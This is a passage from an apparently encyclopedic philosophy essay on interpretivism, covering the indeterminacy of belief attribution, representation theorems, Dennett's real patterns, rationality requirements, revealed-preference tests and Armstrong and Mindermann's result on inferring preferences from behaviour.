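so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and more complicated sentences follow suit. Hilary Putnam argued that no additional theory can remove the problem. If someone adds that "Rome" refers to whatever causes people to use the word, an interpreter can reinterpret "causes" as well. Lewis replied that some referents are more natural than others, and that naturalness breaks the tie.

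This kind of rivalry is less of a problem for interpretivism about belief than it seems. The two readings of "Rome is a city in Italy" are true in the same possible circumstances. Many decision theorists identify the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and on that view both interpreters attribute the same belief. Anyone who thinks that contents are finer than this will still be uneasy, since the rival reading takes "Rome" to refer to a patch of sea 100 miles south of the city, and people who think about Rome don't seem to be thinking about that.

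Quine had a more ambitious argument, in which rival interpretations differ over whether the speaker's beliefs are true. Suppose two theories of the world have the same observable consequences but make different theoretical claims. A translator who has matched all of the speaker's observation sentences could attribute either theory to the speaker. Quine supported this with general considerations about evidence rather than an example. Lewis thought nobody had produced a convincing case of radically different interpretations that both meet all six of his constraints. He added that if someone did, the right conclusion would be that philosophers hadn't yet found all the constraints.

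### Ann and the bank

Lewis thought that ties between interpretations are easy to find if the only constraint is fit with what a person perceives and does. Elliott (2021) sets out Lewis's claim in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. Suppose that Karl always maximises expected utility and revises his degrees of belief correctly in response to evidence. Then at least one assignment of beliefs and desires will perfectly fit whatever he has perceived and chosen, but without limits on what he may believe and desire, a great many others will fit too.

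A small example shows how this can happen. Ann comes to a junction and turns left. There is one bank nearby, and it is down either the left road or the right. Let *p* be her confidence that it is on the left and *v* the value she places on reaching it, with 0 for not reaching it. Then

$$EU(\text{left}) - EU(\text{right}) = pv - (1-p)v = (2p-1)v$$

On the seeker interpretation, Ann is 0.9 sure that the bank is on the left and values reaching it at +10, so left beats right by 0.8 × 10 = 8. On the avoider interpretation, she is only 0.1 sure that it is on the left and values reaching it at −10, because she owes it money, so left beats right by −0.8 × −10 = 8. She therefore turns left on both interpretations, and her preference for left is equally strong. If the left road had a toll that cost her 5, she would pay it on either one. Many other pairs give the same result, such as a confidence of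 0.6 with a value of 40.

Further evidence can distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose Ann can also go home, which is worth 0 to her. A seeker still turns left, but an avoider goes home because turning left might take her to the bank. If Ann turns left anyway, a defender of the avoider interpretation has to change it, for instance by adding that Ann enjoys a walk as long as it doesn't lead to the bank. The table gives the expected utilities.

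| Interpretation | Left | Right | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker: 0.9 sure the bank is on the left, reaching it worth +10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoider: 0.1 sure, reaching it worth −10 | −1 | −9 | 0 |
| Stroller: 0.1 sure, a walk that misses the bank worth +10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The seeker and the stroller now match on all three options, but new information could distinguish them. Suppose a passer-by tells Ann that the bank is on the right, and she believes it. If she is a seeker, her confidence that it is on the left might fall from 0.9 to 0.2. Going right then beats going left by 8 to 2, so she turns round. If she is a stroller, she already believed that the bank was on the right, so she keeps going.

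But suppose that Ann does turn round. It is still possible to save the stroller interpretation, by saying that she treats any sign that the bank is on the right as a sign that it is on the left, and the other way round. For every piece of evidence *e*, the defender sets

$$C_{\text{stroller}}(\text{left} \mid e) = 1 - C_{\text{seeker}}(\text{left} \mid e)$$

This breaks no law of probability, and the stroller will now go wherever the seeker goes, whatever Ann sees or hears. When the stroller sees the bank on the left, she becomes convinced it is on the right and goes left to avoid it.

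Her words need not rule out the rival interpretation either. If she says "The bank is on the left", its defender can claim that she uses "left" to mean right. Davidson noticed the same trade-off between belief and meaning in the case of someone who calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that this person means green by "blue" and has true beliefs about emeralds, or means blue by it and has false ones.

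Ann's reaction to seeing or hearing where the bank is separates the seeker from the stroller, but only if one assumes that she roughly believes what she sees and hears. Interpretivists usually assume this, since it is part of Lewis's principle of charity and of Dennett's rule that an observer should begin with the beliefs a system ought to have. But the assumption doesn't follow from predictive success, because the perverse stroller interpretation predicts every choice that the seeker interpretation does. Dennett's "most predictive" interpretation will be unique in cases like Ann's only if reasonableness, or something else besides prediction, helps determine which interpretation is best.

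### Credences and utilities from preferences

Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage each proved a representation theorem that seems to refute Lewis's claim. Roughly, if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, those preferences maximise expected utility on just one system of graded beliefs and desires (with the desires unique only up to a choice of scale). If so, Ann's choices alone should rule out the stroller interpretation.

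Elliott argues that Lewis and the theorems are both right because they describe choices differently, but that the theorems' descriptions are a problem for an interpreter who starts from physical facts. Applying Savage's theorem to Ann requires information such as that she prefers being sure of reaching the bank to being sure of a walk without it. An observer sees only that she went through a certain door. Whether she took herself to be choosing a bank depends on what she believed was behind the door, which is what the observer was trying to find out. On the perverse stroller interpretation, she believed she was avoiding a bank when she walked into one.

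Even if the observer somehow knew all of Ann's preferences, there would be more than one way to represent them, as Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. The theorems give a unique set of probabilities only if we assume that people maximise expected utility. Without that assumption, the same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that don't obey the laws of probability. Suppose, for example, that we replace each of Ann's degrees of belief *C* with *B* = 1 + 9*C*, so that certainty is 10 and complete disbelief is 1. Her 0.9 becomes 9.1 and her 0.1 becomes 1.9, which add up to 11 instead of 1. If we also assume that she weights each outcome by (*B* − 1)/9, we get the same preferences as before. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue more generally that attempts to define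 degrees of belief and utilities through these theorems fail.

It is unclear whether these interpretations are real rivals. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares degrees of belief with mass, where the same quantity can be represented by 2, 2000 or 4.40925, depending on whether one uses kilograms, grams or pounds. Replacing *C* with 1 + 9*C* looks like a change of this kind. Replacing *C* with its square, so that Ann has 0.81 for left and 0.01 for right, could also be a change of scale, though an odd one. Or it could be the claim that she is only 81 per cent sure of one possibility and 1 per cent sure of the other, and so has incoherent beliefs, which she makes up for by giving improbable outcomes extra weight. That would be a different view of her psychology. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses when two representations are merely different ways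 of describing the same thing. For an interpretivist, a lot will depend on whether confidence shows up anywhere other than in choices, for example in how strongly Ann asserts things or how surprised she is when they turn out to be false.

### Two bettors and one noisy pattern

The rival interpretations so far all give the same predictions about what Ann will do, once their defenders have adjusted them enough. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) describes a kind of indeterminacy in which the rivals' predictions differ. He begins with pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black bars, and then changes some of the dots at random. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett holds that there is a real pattern in the dots if some description of them takes fewer bits, whether or not anyone has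 thought of it.

Two people, Jones and Brown, bet on what the next dot will be. Jones bets on plain bars and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has noticed some regularity in what Jones treats as random noise, so he expects errors only 5 per cent of the time, but each of his predictions takes more work. Brown says that the pattern he sees is more real than the one Jones sees. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because he can make more bets. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real, and that which one to use depends on how serious errors are and how much effort one can put in.

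Dennett's measure of a pattern makes it possible to say when the two descriptions tie. If a fraction ε of the dots are exceptions to a rule, recording which ones takes about *H*(ε) bits per dot, where

$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Suppose Jones is wrong about a quarter of the dots. Then his exceptions take about 730 bits for a 900-dot picture, and Brown's take about 258. If Brown's rule is 472 bits longer than Jones's, the two complete descriptions are the same length. With 1,800 dots, the gap between the lists of exceptions doubles to 944 bits, but Brown states his rule only once, so his complete description is now shorter. The example shows that a cruder pattern can be real and worth using, but it doesn't produce two descriptions that remain equally good as the data grows.

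In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones have rival interpretations of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they simplify her differently, so they sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Each treats his own failures as noise. Suppose that over 1,000 predictions both are right 800 times, both are wrong 100 times, and each is right in 50 of the remaining 100 cases, so that both have a success rate of 85 per cent. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can improve by borrowing from the other. Dennett holds that in such a case there is no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

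Dennett applies this even to suicide. Brown might predict that Ella will take her own life, and Jones that she won't. If she does, Dennett says, Brown hasn't necessarily had the better interpretation all along, because this is only one of Jones's mistaken predictions. The evidence would no doubt favour Brown in the last moments, but an earlier prediction would have required the kind of physical detail that both interpretations leave out. But Dennett thinks an interpretation is simply wrong if its defender has to keep inventing excuses, such as that someone thought the bullets in a gun were chocolates wrapped in foil.

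This example is flawed because it counts only hits and misses. Suppose that where they disagree, Brown and Jones each assign probability 0.9 to their own prediction. For every two such cases, one that Brown gets right and one that he gets wrong, his interpretation assigns the two outcomes a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The same goes for Jones. A third interpretation, on which Ella is torn in these cases and could go either way, assigns them 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The third interpretation therefore does better than both, and on the best-theory reading of interpretivism Ella is torn. Dennett could reply that perhaps no sensible set of beliefs and desires makes her torn in just those cases, since a mixture of two coherent people need not be a coherent person. This may be true of some people, but a stable tie requires both rivals to do well and no intelligible interpretation to lie between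 them, so such ties are rarer than the example suggests.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson accepted that there is always more than one good interpretation of a person, but this didn't worry him. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. In the same way, he thought, different interpretations capture the same facts about a person's thoughts.

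The analogy with temperature scales seems right about some of the cases. A rule converts each of Davidson's two readings of "Rome" into the other, and another does the same for *C* and 1 + 9*C*, just as a rule converts Fahrenheit into Celsius. After the conversion, there is nothing left to disagree about. Dennett calls the analogy flawed because it leaves out cases like Ella's, where the two interpreters would place different bets. Two people who differ only in using Fahrenheit or Celsius would place the same bets.

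Rival interpretations can make identical predictions and still differ in ways that matter. A simple rule converts the seeker interpretation of Ann into the perverse stroller interpretation, and both predict the same choices. But when the bank is on the left and she can see it, one implies that she has a true belief about where it is and the other that she has a false one. Fahrenheit and Celsius, by contrast, never disagree about whether it is freezing. The two interpretations of the person who calls emeralds "blue" also conflict in this way, though Davidson was content for interpreters to choose either, provided they stuck to it.

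Davidson did not think there could be full-blown indeterminacy of Dennett's kind. According to Curry's *Interpretivism and norms* (2020), Davidson held that there is a correct answer to whether someone has a given attitude, because any real difference between two interpretations affects how intelligible the person is. The correct interpretation is the one that makes the person most intelligible. This deals with the perverse stroller, who is barely intelligible. But it's hard to see why a single interpretation should always make someone most intelligible. Ann seems no more or less intelligible if she is 0.9 sure of the bank's location and mildly wants to go there than if she is less sure and wants to go more. More of her choices might separate these two interpretations, but intelligibility alone does not, and Davidson gives no proof that something always will.

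### Living with ties

Dennett accepts that rival interpretations can tie, but denies that this defeats realism. One pattern in someone's behaviour doesn't rule out another, so two rival interpretations can both be objectively good, and it can be an objective fact that no interpretation is better than these two. He thinks that in cases of self-deception or contradictory belief there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes, although there will be a fact about why there isn't one.

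This does mean changing his biconditional, which refers to "the most predictive interpretation" as if there were only one. Elliott describes the usual treatment of ties, which is to count it as indeterminate which of the tied interpretations is true. Applied to belief, this gives:

- *x* determinately believes that *p* if and only if every interpretation of *x* that is tied for best includes the belief that *p*.
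- It is indeterminate whether *x* believes that *p* if some of these interpretations include it and others don't.

Byrne makes a similar suggestion about the ideal interpreter. If two people are physically identical and live in identical surroundings, the interpreter should count both as indeterminately having the disputed belief, rather than attributing it to only one of them. Any difference in belief would then still require a physical difference.

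The amendment weakens the objection considerably. Ella determinately has all the attitudes that Brown and Jones agree on, which are most of her attitudes. Even the seeker and stroller interpretations both attribute to Ann the belief that there is a bank down one of the two roads. The interpretivist can therefore reject premise 4 as a claim about every attitude but accept it for nearly all of them.

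The remaining objection is that indeterminacy undermines people's authority about themselves. Several philosophers, including Searle, argued against Quine that people know what they mean and believe, and that it would be strange to tell someone there was nothing there to know. Curry doubts that people have much of this authority. On Curry's view, they have evidence about their own passing thoughts and feelings that others lack, but they have no direct access to their beliefs and have well-documented blind spots about their own attitudes. An interpretivist can also require an interpretation to fit what Ella says and thinks about herself. If she would sincerely and consistently say that she prefers lobster, this counts against the interpretation on which she prefers steak. If the two interpretations are still tied, it is easier to believe that her mind isn't made up.

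### Ciphers and the improved thermostat

Dennett thinks that, for human beings, the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations matters in theory but hardly at all in practice. He uses McCarthy's analogy with codebreaking, in which a person's life is like a very long coded message. The longer the message, the less likely it is to have two unrelated decipherings. A simple cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys, and a three-letter message could be almost any three-letter word. But about 30 letters are usually enough to leave only one key that produces sensible English.

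The analogy works well against accidental ties. If an interpretation of Ella fits her first year at university by luck, it will probably fail to fit her second. The analogy does not work against systematic rivals, and Dennett's wording allows for this, since he speaks only of decipherings that are systematically *unrelated*. An interpretation that shifts every name's reference by 100 miles fits a long text as well as a short one, and so does the perverse account of Ann. The codebreaker's other assumption, that the message makes sense, does count against the perverse account. The analogy is also limited because a coded message has an author who meant something by it before anyone tried to decipher it. If we already accept that there is a fact about what people believe, the analogy can show that interpreters will find it, but it can't show interpretivists that there is such a fact.

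Dennett's more important argument concerns what a system's states are about. A simple thermostat has no concept of heat, so we can say only that it can believe that the *A* is too *F*, and that if it wants the *A* to be less *F* it should do *K*. With different attachments, the same device could regulate the speed of a train or the level of water in a tank. If its state is about a particular boiler, this is only because someone has connected it to that boiler.

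Each thing Dennett adds to the thermostat makes it harder to reinterpret. Once it has its eye, its ear and its geography, nobody can simply attach it to a train, because its states would make no sense there. It would need an environment with rooms, people and winters to work at all. The environment also constrains the device. If someone moves it to new surroundings, it will detect the change and go into a different state. As the device becomes richer, fewer interpretations fit its internal states, until only one does in practice, though Dennett thinks there are always others in principle.

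People are at the far end of this scale. Swapping a person's environment without their noticing would take something like Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet that is an exact copy of this one except for something nobody can detect, such as the chemical make-up of the liquid in its rivers. Even then, it still seems clear that people's beliefs are about the boiler in their own cellar and not its counterpart on the other planet, because the one in their cellar is the one they have been dealing with.

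This argument is convincing about subject matter, since there is no serious possibility that all of Ella's thoughts about lobster are really about train speeds. It is less effective against the trade-off between belief and desire, because the seeker and stroller interpretations of Ann are both about the same bank and the same two roads. More senses and more options make the stroller interpretation stranger, since its defender must say that Ann's eyes, ears and friends all mislead her in the same systematic way. But its strangeness rules it out, rather than a failure to fit her behaviour.

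### The priest and the deacon

Curry argues that interpretivists should accept much more indeterminacy than Dennett does. In Curry's example, a priest and a deacon disagree about whether a parishioner believes in the resurrection. She has said at Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", and the deacon concludes that she doesn't believe it. The priest thinks she does, because she goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed. The two agree about how she behaves, what she thinks from moment to moment and how she feels. They differ only about which pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour amounts to believing in the resurrection.

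Other interpretivists would try to settle which interpretation is correct with a norm for all interpreters. For Davidson the norm is to make people intelligible, and for Dennett it is to predict what they do. Bruno Mölder appeals to the standards of the community, on which the correct attribution is roughly the one that competent ordinary interpreters would have no good reason to revise. Curry cites evidence that people attribute beliefs for many other purposes, such as judging others or managing how they appear, and that the way they do it varies between and within cultures. Some norms may serve an interpreter's purposes better than others, but that doesn't make the remaining attributions false, just as people don't see the wrong colour merely because a bear is better at spotting raspberries. Curry concludes that the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model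 of that belief but not relative to the deacon's.

One awkward result is that if the deacon adopts the priest's way of thinking, he is now right that she believes and was previously right that she didn't, although nothing about her has changed. Curry plays down how often such cases occur, since upbringing and social pressure make people's models of belief very similar. The priest and the deacon will agree about most other parishioners.

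It may be better to see this as a disagreement about a word. Two people who agree that a man is 180 centimetres tall can still disagree about whether he is "tall", and no one thinks this makes his height indeterminate. Curry concedes something close to this, since the priest and the deacon might both build a more detailed model of this particular woman and agree that her attitude is sceptical but reverent. If they can, there is a fact about her state of mind, and the only question is whether to call it belief. Curry is right that the two men's standards, unlike Fahrenheit and Celsius, pick out different patterns in her life. But their disagreement is much less troubling than Ella's case, in which two interpreters expect different behaviour from her and there is nothing further for them to agree on.

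### Why the simplest systems do worst

The liberality and indeterminacy objections are independent in principle, but they tend to apply to the same systems. A thermostat is an extreme case for both. It does so little that a single rule about heating predicts all its behaviour, without any need to attribute beliefs, and many different interpretations fit it. If a system responds to many kinds of evidence in many ways, a simple rule won't predict its behaviour and few interpretations will fit it. Dennett's improvements to the thermostat therefore make attributing beliefs to it somewhat useful for prediction, and make it clear that those beliefs are about heating.

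This suggests that interpretivists could also exclude thermostats by requiring that a system's best interpretations largely agree about what it believes. Dennett comes close to this when he says that we credit a device with beliefs about heat once we can't imagine it working anywhere else. A system can fail this requirement even if attributing beliefs and desires to it greatly improves our predictions. An observer can predict a chess program's moves far better by supposing that it wants to win than by using any simple rule. But if its only contact with the world is a stream of coded moves, the same program could be directing two small armies whose units happen to move like chess pieces. We would then have very good reason to think it has some goal, but little reason to attribute any particular one.

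## Rationality as a requirement on having attitudes

One way to tighten interpretivism is to hold that *x* has attitudes only if the best interpretation of *x* makes its attitudes and acts sufficiently rational. Dennett and Lewis already look for interpretations that make a subject rational, and this proposal adds that a system which falls too far short of rationality has no attitudes. This might help with the liberality objection, since some things that fit an attribution could fail the requirement. It might also help with the indeterminacy objection, since where two interpretations fit a person equally well, one may make the person less rational than the requirement allows.

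Whether a rationality requirement helps depends on what rationality means. Structural rationality is coherence among a subject's attitudes and between those attitudes and the subject's actions. Substantive rationality is having attitudes that are reasonable given one's evidence and situation. Someone who believes without evidence that the moon is hollow, and whose other beliefs and plans all fit with that belief, is structurally rational but not substantively rational.

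### The robot and the cylinders

Christian List and Philip Pettit propose rationality standards in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, adapts their example of a robot that moves among cylinders and sets upright any that are lying down. An observer credits the robot with the desire that the cylinders stand upright and, when one is lying down, the belief that it is lying down. When the observer then topples a cylinder, the robot puts it back up. List and Pettit think that the robot's performance settles which attitudes it has, and that its wiring is at most indirect evidence about how it will perform.

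They hold its attitudes to three standards:

- Attitudes must answer to the facts. The robot should believe that a cylinder has fallen when one has, and stop believing it once the cylinder is upright. A robot that never noticed cylinders on its left would do badly here.
- Attitudes must cohere with one another. The robot should not believe that the same cylinder is both upright and fallen.
- Attitudes must issue in action. If the robot wants the cylinders upright and believes that one has fallen, it should go and lift it, provided nothing stops it.

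These standards exclude some things. Suppose a second machine rolls about at random and occasionally nudges a fallen cylinder upright. An observer could credit it with the same desire, but it would ignore most fallen cylinders and knock over many standing ones. The observer could keep interpreting the machine as rational only by attributing different desires to it every few seconds.

But the lectern meets the rationality requirement. Dennett's lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world, which is false. Suppose instead that it believes only that it is where it is, and wants only to stay wherever it is. Its belief is always true, even after someone pushes it across the room. Its one belief and one desire can't conflict, and it always acts on them. By all three standards it is more rational than List and Pettit's robot, which presumably sometimes misses a cylinder, and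 far more rational than any person.

A system can be incoherent only if it has several attitudes that might conflict, and it can fail to act on a desire only if it has something else to do. Simpler systems have fewer ways to be irrational, so a bare requirement of structural rationality is hardest for complicated systems such as people to meet and easiest for the simple systems that the liberality objection is about.

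### When a consistency test can fail

An interpretivist could answer that the lectern's passing the test does not count, because the lectern could not have failed it. Economists who study revealed preference (inferring what people prefer from what they choose) have a way to make this precise.

Suppose Ana divides points between a blue account and a red one, and a coin toss will later decide which account pays out. In the first round a red point costs as much as two blue ones, so she can have 100 blue points, 50 red points or a mixture. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round the prices are reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. She could have had her second choice in the first round for the equivalent of 80 blue points out of 100, but she turned it down. In the second round she likewise turned down her first choice, which would have used only 80% of her budget. No utility function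 on which more points are better makes both choices the best available.

Economists call the rule she has broken the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. A chosen bundle *x* is directly revealed preferred to *y* if *x* cost at least as much as *y* when the person chose *x*. It is revealed preferred to *y* if a chain of such direct comparisons leads from *x* to *y*. GARP requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, the person never chooses *y* when *x* costs strictly less. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this condition is exactly what utility maximisation requires. If a finite set of choices satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing and concave function *u* such that, for every choice *x*<sup>i</sup> at prices *p*<sup>i</sup>,

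$$u(x) \le u(x^i) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } p^i \cdot x \le p^i \cdot x^i$$

Whatever the person chose was at least as good as anything else they could afford. Conversely, anyone who maximises a utility function on which more is always better satisfies GARP.

Some sets of budgets make it impossible to violate GARP, whatever the person chooses. If Ana makes only one choice, there is nothing for it to conflict with. The same holds if she makes a hundred choices from budgets whose lines never cross. One of any two such budgets lies entirely inside the other, so when she chooses from the smaller she can't afford anything on the line of the larger. Her choices can therefore reveal a preference only for what she picked from a larger budget over what she picked from a smaller one, and these preferences can't form a cycle. A person who gets steadily richer while prices stay the same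 will therefore satisfy GARP, and so look perfectly rational, even if she chooses what to buy by rolling dice.

In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how demanding such a test is by simulating people who choose at random and counting how many violate GARP. None do when the budgets do not cross. On Ana's two budgets, choices violate GARP only when each falls on the third of its budget line that lies inside the other budget, so a random chooser violates it one time in nine. The chance rises quickly with more crossing budgets.

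Bronars's measure gives the interpretivist a better requirement, that a system behave coherently where a random system would almost certainly not. The lectern fails because it never faces a choice. But a machine that always puts everything in the blue account passes, however many budgets cross, because its choices maximise a utility function that counts only blue points. The interpretivist therefore still needs predictive gain to rule out systems that could have been inconsistent but are consistent because they follow one trivial rule.

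### How consistently people choose

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues 2014) reports an experiment in which 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch-speaking households each made 25 choices online like Ana's. For each choice, a computer drew a budget line at random, and the subject clicked somewhere along it to divide points between a blue and a red account. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out. After the 25 rounds, the computer picked one at random and paid the subject a euro for every four points in the winning account.

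GARP allows only a pass or a fail, so Choi and colleagues also gave each subject a consistency score developed by Afriat. The score is the fraction of each budget that remains when all the budgets are shrunk by the same proportion, just enough to remove every violation. A score of 1 means no violations, and Ana's two choices would score 0.8. For comparison, the experimenters simulated 25,000 people who chose at random.

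| | Subjects | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency score | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Share with no violations | 22.8% | 0% |
| Share scoring above 0.925 | More than half | About 5% |

The test was demanding, since every random chooser failed it, and people did much better than chance. On average, 22.4 of a subject's 25 choices were consistent with one another. But if having attitudes required perfect consistency, 77 per cent of the subjects would have none. The economist Hal Varian suggested that a score of 0.95 is close enough to perfect, and requiring that score would still exclude 55 per cent.

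Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. A tenth of the subjects scored below 0.676, about the average for a random chooser, so any threshold that excludes most random choosers also excludes some people. As Choi and colleagues point out, there is no natural cut-off in the theory. But nobody thinks that these people lack beliefs. They talked, read the instructions and went on with their lives, and an interpreter with access to all of that would find most of what they did reasonable. The experiment tests one unfamiliar skill on one evening. Still, the result shows that interpretivists can't assume that people are coherent in any given domain and then set a high standard for everything else.

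In the same experiment, 29 people almost always put everything in the same account and so scored at or near 1, even though on many of the budget lines this meant buying the more expensive points when the cheaper ones were just as likely to pay out. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added to each person's 25 choices a mirror image of them, with the accounts and prices swapped. Someone who knows that the accounts are equally likely to win has no reason to care about their colour, so the original and mirrored choices should agree. On the combined data the average score fell to 0.733. Unlike GARP, this improved test relies on a judgement about which preferences make sense, namely that it makes no sense to prefer blue money to red money.

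Without a judgement of that kind, an interpreter can always explain an inconsistency away. Ana's two choices are consistent if she likes red points in the first round and blue ones in the second. Choi and colleagues allow that some of their subjects' inconsistencies might reflect preferences that shift with a reference point rather than errors. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, say that some assignment of beliefs and desires would make even very strange behaviour rational, though it might need gerrymandered concepts or desires that nobody would plausibly have. So structural rationality is too strict a requirement if one fixes in advance what people may want, because most people then fail it, and too lax if one doesn't, because nothing fails it.

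### A rational Ann and her mirror image

Structural rationality might still help to choose between interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how many interpretations there are to choose between. They consider a machine that tries to learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. They make its task as easy as possible by giving it the person's whole policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The machine has to infer a reward function *R*, which gives each act in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π.

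Take Ann, and suppose she always turns towards the bank. Let *R* be 1 for turning towards the bank and −1 for turning away, and let *g* be the planner that always picks the act with the highest reward. Then *g*(*R*) = π, so the pair fits. Now define the negative of a planner as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite:

$$(-p)(R) = p(-R)$$

The planner −*g* always picks the act with the *lowest* reward. Give it the reward function −*R*, on which Ann hates going to the bank, and the two minus signs cancel:

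$$(-g)(-R) = g(-(-R)) = g(R) = \pi$$

So an Ann who loathes the bank and always does the worst thing by her own lights takes the same turns as an Ann who likes the bank and plans well. The derivation doesn't require *g* to be perfect, so it also works for a planner with every human bias. Unlike the perverse stroller of the indeterminacy objection, who had false beliefs about where the bank was, the Ann who loathes the bank knows exactly where it is but plans badly.

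Three other pairs fit any policy at all:

| Pair | What Ann wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0) | Nothing | She follows π whatever she wants |
| (*g*, *R*<sub>π</sub>) | To do, in every situation, exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| (−*g*, −*R*<sub>π</sub>) | To do anything except what she does | As badly as possible |

Here *R*<sub>π</sub> gives a value of 1 to whatever Ann would do in a situation and 0 to everything else.

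It is tempting to say that these interpretations are absurdly contrived and that a simpler one must be right. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible interpretation. They measure the complexity *K* of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Take any pair that fits Ann, including the sensible one. A few lines of code are enough to run *p* on *R* and so recover π, and a few more turn π into any of the three pairs in the table. If those lines have length *c*, then

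$$K(g, R_\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every fitting pair (*p*, *R*), and likewise for the other two. Each of the three is therefore within *c* of the simplest interpretation there is. Changing both signs also takes only a short piece of code, so

$$|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)| \le c$$

and simplicity can't distinguish a sensible interpretation from its mirror image either. One could design a programming language in which the sensible pair happened to have the shortest description, but only by deciding beforehand which pair is sensible.

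Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible interpretation is much more complex than the silly ones. In a psychological experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible interpretation must specify how much of each offer reflected a real preference and how much reflected the influence of the digits, and the answer may differ between wine and chocolate. The pair (*g*, *R*<sub>π</sub>) doesn't need these details, because it counts every offer as exactly what the person wanted to pay.

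A rationality requirement does better than simplicity here, at least in part. Suppose that on a more realistic day Ann turns towards the bank at 18 of 20 junctions. If she wants to reach the bank, she makes 2 mistakes, and if she wants to avoid it, she makes 18. Suppose we require that people do what serves their desires at least half the time. Nearly everyone meets this requirement, and it rules out the interpretation that Ann wants to avoid the bank. But if she wants to make exactly the turns she makes, she makes no mistakes. A stricter requirement, say 19 out of 20, rules out the interpretation that she wants to reach the bank but allows this one. A rule that selects the most rational interpretation has the same result.

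Predictive gain counts against *R*<sub>π</sub> for much the same reason as it counted against the lectern's attitudes. Someone who has watched Ann at ten junctions can use her desire to reach the bank to predict her turn at the eleventh, but can't write down the eleventh entry of *R*<sub>π</sub> until she has turned. This is a good practical reason to ignore *R*<sub>π</sub>, but it helps less in principle, because the ideal interpreter knows everything Ann would do and so could write down *R*<sub>π</sub> in full. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one has to add what they call normative assumptions, about which desires people are likely to have and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They think people make such assumptions all the time, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational and could not have learned this from observation alone.

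### Natural properties

Lewis's appeal to naturalness in his reply to Putnam is an assumption of this sort. The most natural properties, perhaps mass and charge, are those that fundamental physics describes, and things that share them really resemble one another. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the most natural ones. Nelson Goodman's "grue" is a standard example of an unnatural property. On one version, an emerald is grue if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

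The evidence that supports a jeweller's belief that all emeralds are green also fits the belief that they are all grue. Lewis held that charity includes a presumption that people generalise in terms of natural properties and have natural basic desires. So the interpreter should take the jeweller to expect green emeralds, and to want a long life rather than to want one only if she was not born on a Monday. The presumption can give way if her behaviour is odd enough.

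Naturalness deals well with *R*<sub>π</sub>, since "turning left here, right there, left again by the church" is a very unnatural object of desire. But it doesn't help with Ann's mirror image, because reaching the bank and avoiding the bank involve the same properties, so neither desire is more natural than the other. The modest requirement that Ann not defeat her own purposes almost all the time rules out the mirror image.

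### Living in a bubble

Robert Williams has spent much of a career studying interpretations that coherence can't exclude. In an interview on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams describes one according to which a person believes that the universe is empty outside her "bubble", the surroundings she can perceive and manipulate.

One can construct such an interpretation from an ordinary one. Suppose Ana posts a parcel to her sister in Lisbon. On the ordinary interpretation, she is 0.9 confident that it will arrive, and she values its arrival at 10 and the walk to the post office at −1, so posting it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. On the bubble interpretation, she believes that there is no Lisbon and no sister, and that the parcel will cease to exist soon after it leaves her sight. She assigns a value of 9 to handing a parcel over a counter, so posting it also has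 an expected utility of 9 − 1 = 8. If a voice on the telephone later tells her that the parcel has arrived, the bubble interpretation assigns a value of 10 to the sequence of handing it over and then hearing that voice.

The recipe works for everything Ana does. Let *b* be a complete history of her bubble, including all her experiences and acts, and let *C* and *V* be her degrees of belief and her desires on the ordinary interpretation. The bubble interpretation gives each history the same probability as before but says that nothing exists outside it, and it sets the history's value to the average value of the worlds *w* that contain it:

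$$V_{\text{bubble}}(b) = \sum_{w} C(w \mid b)\, V(w)$$

Because *b* settles what Ana does and experiences, every act has the same expected utility on both interpretations, before and after any new evidence. So if she maximises expected utility on one interpretation, she also does so on the other.

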